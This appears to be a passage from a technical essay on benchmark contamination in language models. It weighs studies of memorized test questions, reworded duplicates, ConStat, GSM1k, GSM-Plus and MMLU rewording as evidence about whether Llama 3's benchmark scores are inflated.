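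A single copy of the test questions in the training data made the models assign a noticeably higher probability to the correct solutions. But scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at about 100. Meta's near-zero gain on MATH is therefore compatible with some leaked problems in the corpus, if each appeared only a few times.

The gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Even models that had seen 316 copies scored between 0.00% and 0.02%. They conclude that the models had memorized text and learned no mathematics. That seems right for these models, but they were so small that they could solve almost nothing on their own. A larger model might adapt a memorized solution to a reworded problem.

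Whether a gain survives rewording depends on what the model has to remember. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026, not the Singh who compared overlap metrics) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values and no clue to which was correct. Singh fine-tuned one copy of each model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, then compared the two copies on the same tasks. Having seen the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points with the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording. The model needed to recall only one short fact for each task, and rewording did not change that fact.

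### Reworded duplicates that text matching misses

All these pre-training experiments planted mainly exact copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked instead for training texts that pose the same problem in different words. They searched 1% of the pre-training text and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, a model with a public corpus. A program picked out texts similar in meaning to test questions, and a language model judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other.

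Every problem in MBPP, the Python benchmark, had at least one such duplicate. A standard filter that looks for shared runs of 13 tokens would have removed 0.10% of the duplicates found, and all the filters tested would together have removed 0.57%. Filters can therefore flag very little of a benchmark even when the corpus contains an equivalent of every question.

It is less clear whether this counts as contamination. One of the duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, a routine exercise that many people have written without seeing MBPP. A model that learns to flatten lists from it has learned something useful, much like a model that learns a trivia answer from a dictionary.

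To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The largest gains, up to 22 points, came on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so this gain doesn't measure how much natural duplicates had raised any of Olmo 3's scores. On MBPP, where natural duplicates are widespread, reworded copies added about 9 points on the half used for fine-tuning and 7 on the other, according to an earlier version of the paper. Each score had a standard error of more than 3 points.

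The MuSR result shows that Meta's method can miss inflated scores. Accuracy on MuSR rose about equally on the half of the questions with duplicates and the half without. If flagged and clean questions both gain 20 points, there is no difference between them for the method to detect, so the estimated performance gain is zero even though the whole score is 20 points too high.

I doubt that this happens on such a scale in ordinary pre-training. Models trained by Wei and colleagues, and by Bordt and colleagues, did little or no better on questions that had not been planted. Spiesberger and colleagues also used step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught Olmo 3 how to approach that type of puzzle. But they found gains of 10 to 11 points on unseen MuSR questions when duplicates made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

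### What forgetting predicts for Llama 3

Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the smallest model had by far the most text relative to its size. The table uses the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Compute-optimal tokens | 15 trillion as a multiple | HellaSwag gain | PiQA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.16 trillion | 94 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 70B | 1.4 trillion | 11 | 14.8 | 7.9 |
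| 405B | 8.1 trillion | 1.9 | 14.3 | 8.1 |

If memorized questions caused these gains, the 8B model should show a much smaller gain than the 405B model, because it has less capacity and had far more opportunity to forget. Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment is the closest parallel because it also trained both models on the same corpus, which was about 16 times the compute-optimal amount for the smaller model and 2 times for the larger. The larger model showed 2.5 times as much inflation, whereas Llama 3's gains hardly change over a fifty-fold range of sizes. None of these papers makes this comparison, but I think it suggests that memorized questions may not explain the whole gap on HellaSwag and PiQA.

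The corpus may, however, have contained many copies of each question, spread throughout training. Meta's removal of duplicates makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the limit on repeated lines applied only within each batch of documents. With enough copies, model size stops mattering, as all four models in the first table scored about 96% at 144 copies. But matching even the proportion of copies that left a 19-point effect in Bordt and Pawelczyk's model would take roughly 10,000 copies of each question in 15 trillion tokens. An 8B model has more capacity than theirs and might need fewer, but probably still a great many.

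Some recent models have retained test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given a few HumanEval problems, wrote out others that were not in the prompt, reproducing 96% of the benchmark with its reference solutions. None of the four models in the study reproduced any HellaSwag or PiQA questions, but the test required a word-for-word match of the question, options and answer, so it would have missed a model that remembered only the correct ending.

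Late exposure to test questions could also explain a lasting effect in the 8B model, but only if it came in a short final stretch of training. In the 124M model, training on five times the compute-optimal amount of fresh text erased the effect of even 144 copies. The equivalent for Llama 3 8B would be 0.8 trillion tokens, or about the last 5% of its training. For the 405B model it would be 40 trillion, far more than its entire training run. The small model's forgetting rate may not apply to these larger models, particularly because learning rates usually fall toward the end of training, which slows forgetting. Even so, late exposure helps explain why the 8B model's gain isn't zero, but not why it equals the 405B model's.

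I find the third reply the most plausible. The 405B model already answers more questions correctly without help, so it has less room to improve, and it may have memorized more without gaining more. The experiments show signs of this. Among Bordt and colleagues' compute-optimal models, 144 copies of the test questions added 54 points to the smallest model's score and 43 to the largest's, because both ended up near the maximum score. With four copies, though, the larger models gained more. It would also be quite a coincidence if greater memorization and less room to improve canceled out almost exactly on two benchmarks and at three model sizes.

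Schaeffer and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result, in which larger models lost the benefit of contamination more readily when trained on extra fresh text. But those models were also trained on proportionally more text, which made each copy of the test data a smaller share of the total, whereas Llama 3's three sizes were trained on about the same amount.

A cause that doesn't depend on memorization would more easily explain the flat pattern. For example, common wording in the correct answers could give all three models a similar advantage on the flagged questions. Memorization could still explain part of the models' advantage, probably more of it in the 405B model than in the 8B.

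## Tests with new, reworded and reformatted questions

Researchers who can't search a model's training data can still test the model on questions it hasn't seen. If it does well on a benchmark because it memorized the questions, it should do worse on comparable new ones. Writing comparable questions is difficult, though, and a model will also do worse if the new ones are harder.

### Using other models to correct for difficulty

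*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect on scores. It counts a model as contaminated if the model scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would predict, based on how other models do on both. Leaked questions therefore count only if they raise the score. A model can also count as contaminated without being trained on any test questions, if its developer made many versions and released the one that scored best on the benchmark.

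The method starts with a reference benchmark, which can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new questions of the same type, or another benchmark for the same skill. About 20 reference models take both tests. Dekoninck and colleagues rank the scores on each test, pair them by rank, and fit a smooth curve that converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original. If the new questions are harder, the reference models do worse on them too, and the curve allows for it. Then

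estimated inflation = actual score − score predicted from the reference benchmark.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. From that score, the curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To check whether chance could explain the result, they resample the questions and the reference models many times and recalculate. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much inflation in an uncontaminated model.

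They validated the method by fine-tuning small models on half of a benchmark and using the other half to measure the true inflation. Estimates from new questions were close to the true inflation, but estimates from reworded questions could miss it entirely. Training Llama 2 7B on reworded GSM8K problems inflated its GSM8K score by 50 points. The estimate was 56 points with new questions and -7 with reworded ones. A model that passes a rewording test may therefore still be heavily contaminated.

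None of the reference models, which included several Llama models, did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions. The results below are for Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, on new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, whereas Meta's contamination table covers Llama 3.1.

| Benchmark | Score (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | p-value (%) | Meta's estimated gain, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
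| ARC (school science) | 69.0 | 6.6 | 0.03 | Not in Meta's table |
| MMLU | 76.5 | 3.4 | 6 | – |
| HellaSwag | 86.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 14.8 |
| GSM8K | 81.6 | 2.1 | 15 | 0.1 |

Only the ARC result remains significant after correction for the number of tests, but Dekoninck and colleagues think the model is highly likely to be contaminated on several benchmarks.

ConStat removes any advantage that Llama 3 70B shares with the reference models, which makes the two HellaSwag figures less contradictory than they look. If common wording makes some correct endings easier for every model, Meta's figure includes that effect but ConStat's doesn't. The same would be true of leaked questions that appeared in every developer's corpus. ConStat's 2.9 points mean that Llama 3 70B has only a small advantage over its peers, but they don't measure how much contamination the models have in common.

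### Newly written problems to match GSM8K

The data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a new set of problems closely modelled on GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang who surveyed developers) describes the test, which has 1,205 problems and cost about $180,000. The writers saw three GSM8K examples at a time, had to produce problems with a set number of steps, and could not use language models. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. It then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's.

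GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. The team withheld the problems but committed to publishing them by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on GSM1k too.

The largest drop for any model was 8 points, and the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. The results for Llama 3, again the April 2024 release, depend on the prompt. "Instruct" marks the versions that Meta trained further to follow instructions.

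| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop, standard prompt | Drop, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 | -3.4 |
| 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

For the 70B model, this agrees with Meta's near-zero gain on GSM8K. A drop of 1.1 points is well within the margin of error of about 3 points either way for tests of this size.

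The 8B model is harder to judge because its score depends on the prompt. The standard prompt begins with five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, while the alternative uses solved problems from elsewhere and slightly different wording for the answers. Changing the prompt raised the 8B model's GSM1k score by 8.6 points, which is more than the drop the test was meant to detect. With the alternative prompt, neither 8B version showed a significant drop.

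Even a real drop of 5 points wouldn't contradict Meta's estimate of 0.0 for the 8B model, because that estimate wouldn't reflect anything that helped equally on all GSM8K questions, such as training on close imitations of them.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that such indirect routes matter. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The score of one mathematics model, Math-Shepherd, dropped by 7.2 points although the model gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though these models assigned the text a high probability and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems.

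### Why a drop on altered questions can mislead

Meta ran its own comparison using GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Llama 3's scores on GSM-Plus as substantially lower than on GSM8K, and suggests that such tests can indicate overfitting, where a model learns the benchmark better than the underlying skill. But most of the changes in GSM-Plus make the questions harder or ask for something different.

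*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) alters each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions in eight ways. GPT-4 drafted the changes and people corrected them. Some versions only reword the question or replace its numbers with others that have the same number of digits. Others add a step, insert irrelevant facts, ask for a different quantity, or remove a fact, in which case the correct response is to point out that information is missing.

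Rewording the questions or making simple changes to their numbers had little effect on the 25 models tested, and some did slightly better. A model that had memorized the answers should have done much worse when the numbers changed, because the remembered answers would be wrong. Adding steps to the questions cut most models' accuracy by more than 40%, and most failed almost completely when a necessary fact was missing.

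Llama 2 70B scored 56.7% on GSM8K and 40.0% on GSM-Plus. If it got almost none of the missing-fact questions right, those questions account for about 7 points of the 17-point drop, since they make up an eighth of the set. Failing them shows that the model tries to answer unanswerable questions, which is a weakness but only weak evidence about memorization. Li and colleagues did not test Llama 3, and Meta did not break down Llama 3's result by type of change. Llama 3's scores on just the questions with changed numbers could be informative.

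### Rewording MMLU

Meta could not give an estimate for some benchmarks, including MMLU. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) provides one for MMLU and reports a rewording test that included Llama 3.3 70B, a later model in the Llama 3 family.

They sampled 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They searched the web for the first 150 characters of each question and collected the text snippets from the top five results. They flagged a question if the snippets contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. This flagged 71 questions, or 13.8%. The search shows that these questions are online, but not that any model trained on them. Each subject's rate is also based on only nine questions, so the highest, 66.7% for philosophy, represents six questions.

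Their "estimated performance gain" of 4.0 points is not the quantity that Meta and Singh and colleagues report under that name. They simply multiplied accuracy by the flagged share and then by 0.4:

0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.04.

This amounts to assuming that models score about 30 points higher on flagged questions than on clean ones, which is the difference a contamination analysis is supposed to measure. It therefore doesn't supply Meta's missing MMLU figure.

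The rewording test found a measurable drop in Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy. GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways, by paraphrasing them and by replacing key names with descriptions. The model scored 77.1% on the originals, 63.5% on the paraphrases and 62.5% on the versions with descriptions. The 13.6-point drop on the paraphrases is slightly larger than the margin of error, which is roughly 13 points for about 100 questions. The true margin is probably smaller because the same questions appear in both forms.

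It is less clear that memorization caused the drop. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points on the paraphrases and DeepSeek-V3 lost 10.4, as would be expected if the rewriting had made the questions harder or less clear, though widespread contamination could produce the same pattern. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points, perhaps because it wrote the paraphrases. ConStat corrects for differences in difficulty, and with that correction Llama 3 70B showed no significant problem on reworded questions.

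One result also raises doubts about the testing itself. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2% on the original questions, when guessing would give 25%. A fault in how Reddy M and Karmakar's program ran the model or read its answers seems a more likely cause than the unusual form of memorization they propose, especially since R1 also scored zero when asked to fill in a missing word. The other five models succeeded at that task at least half the time.

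That fill-in task was part of a third experiment, in which they hid either a word of the question or one of its wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B supplied the missing word exactly for 54.3% of questions, but a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from context. It reproduced the hidden wrong answer exactly for 13.1%, which is better evidence of exposure, although some wrong answers are easy to infer from the other options.

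### Practice on the type of task

A model can also score higher on a benchmark after practice on the same type of question, even if it never saw the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They mention Llama 3 as a subtle case, because Meta used benchmark results to help choose the model's training data mix.

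One study compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it, 56 in all. For the same amount of computing, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The study then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both differences shrank to 0.5 points and were no longer significant. In a further check that used only the older models, fine-tuning on some of this material recreated differences of about the original size.

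This could still be contamination if the newer models had memorized more of MMLU. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models on ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, which compares the probabilities of the answers without listing them as options, the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Because the questions were the same in both formats but the advantage appeared in only one, skill at multiple choice explains it better than memorized questions do.

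The comparison can't rule out contamination that older and newer models share. But it suggests that whatever produced Llama 3's 14-point gain on HellaSwag was not unique to recent models, which is consistent with ConStat's small estimate.

Neither overlap statistics nor new questions would reliably detect this kind of practice. It helps on flagged and clean questions alike, so Meta's estimated gain does not capture it. It should also help on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so a small drop from GSM8K to GSM1k is compatible with a great deal of practice on school mathematics. The GSM8K score may still be a fair measure of how well the model solves such problems, but a poor guide to whether one developer's training methods are better than another's.

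### When rewriting changes the test

Rewriting a benchmark is much cheaper than commissioning a new one, but the rewritten version may test something else. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) judge rewritten benchmarks on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting. Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it trains on the originals.

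Both measures compare results question by question because averages can hide changes. Suppose a clean model gets only the first two of five questions right in the original wording, and only the last two right after rewriting. It scores 40% both times, but its result is the same on just one question, so fidelity is 0.2. An unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity but may have poor resistance. Replacing GSM8K with history questions would improve resistance but lower fidelity.

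Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and ARC. The methods ranged from swapping synonyms and translating into Chinese to generating new questions from old ones. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks, then deliberately contaminated them by fine-tuning on the benchmarks. No method made all five benchmarks significantly more resistant to contamination than leaving them unchanged, and none did well on both resistance and fidelity. Because fine-tuning gives a model little chance to forget, resistance might look better after ordinary pre-training. Fidelity doesn't depend on the contamination step, so any problems with it would remain.

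Sun and colleagues did not assess benchmarks written from scratch, such as GSM1k, so their results matter more for the MMLU rewording test. No uncontaminated model took both the original and reworded MMLU questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of Llama 3.3's 13.6-point drop came from lost familiarity and how much from changes to the questions.
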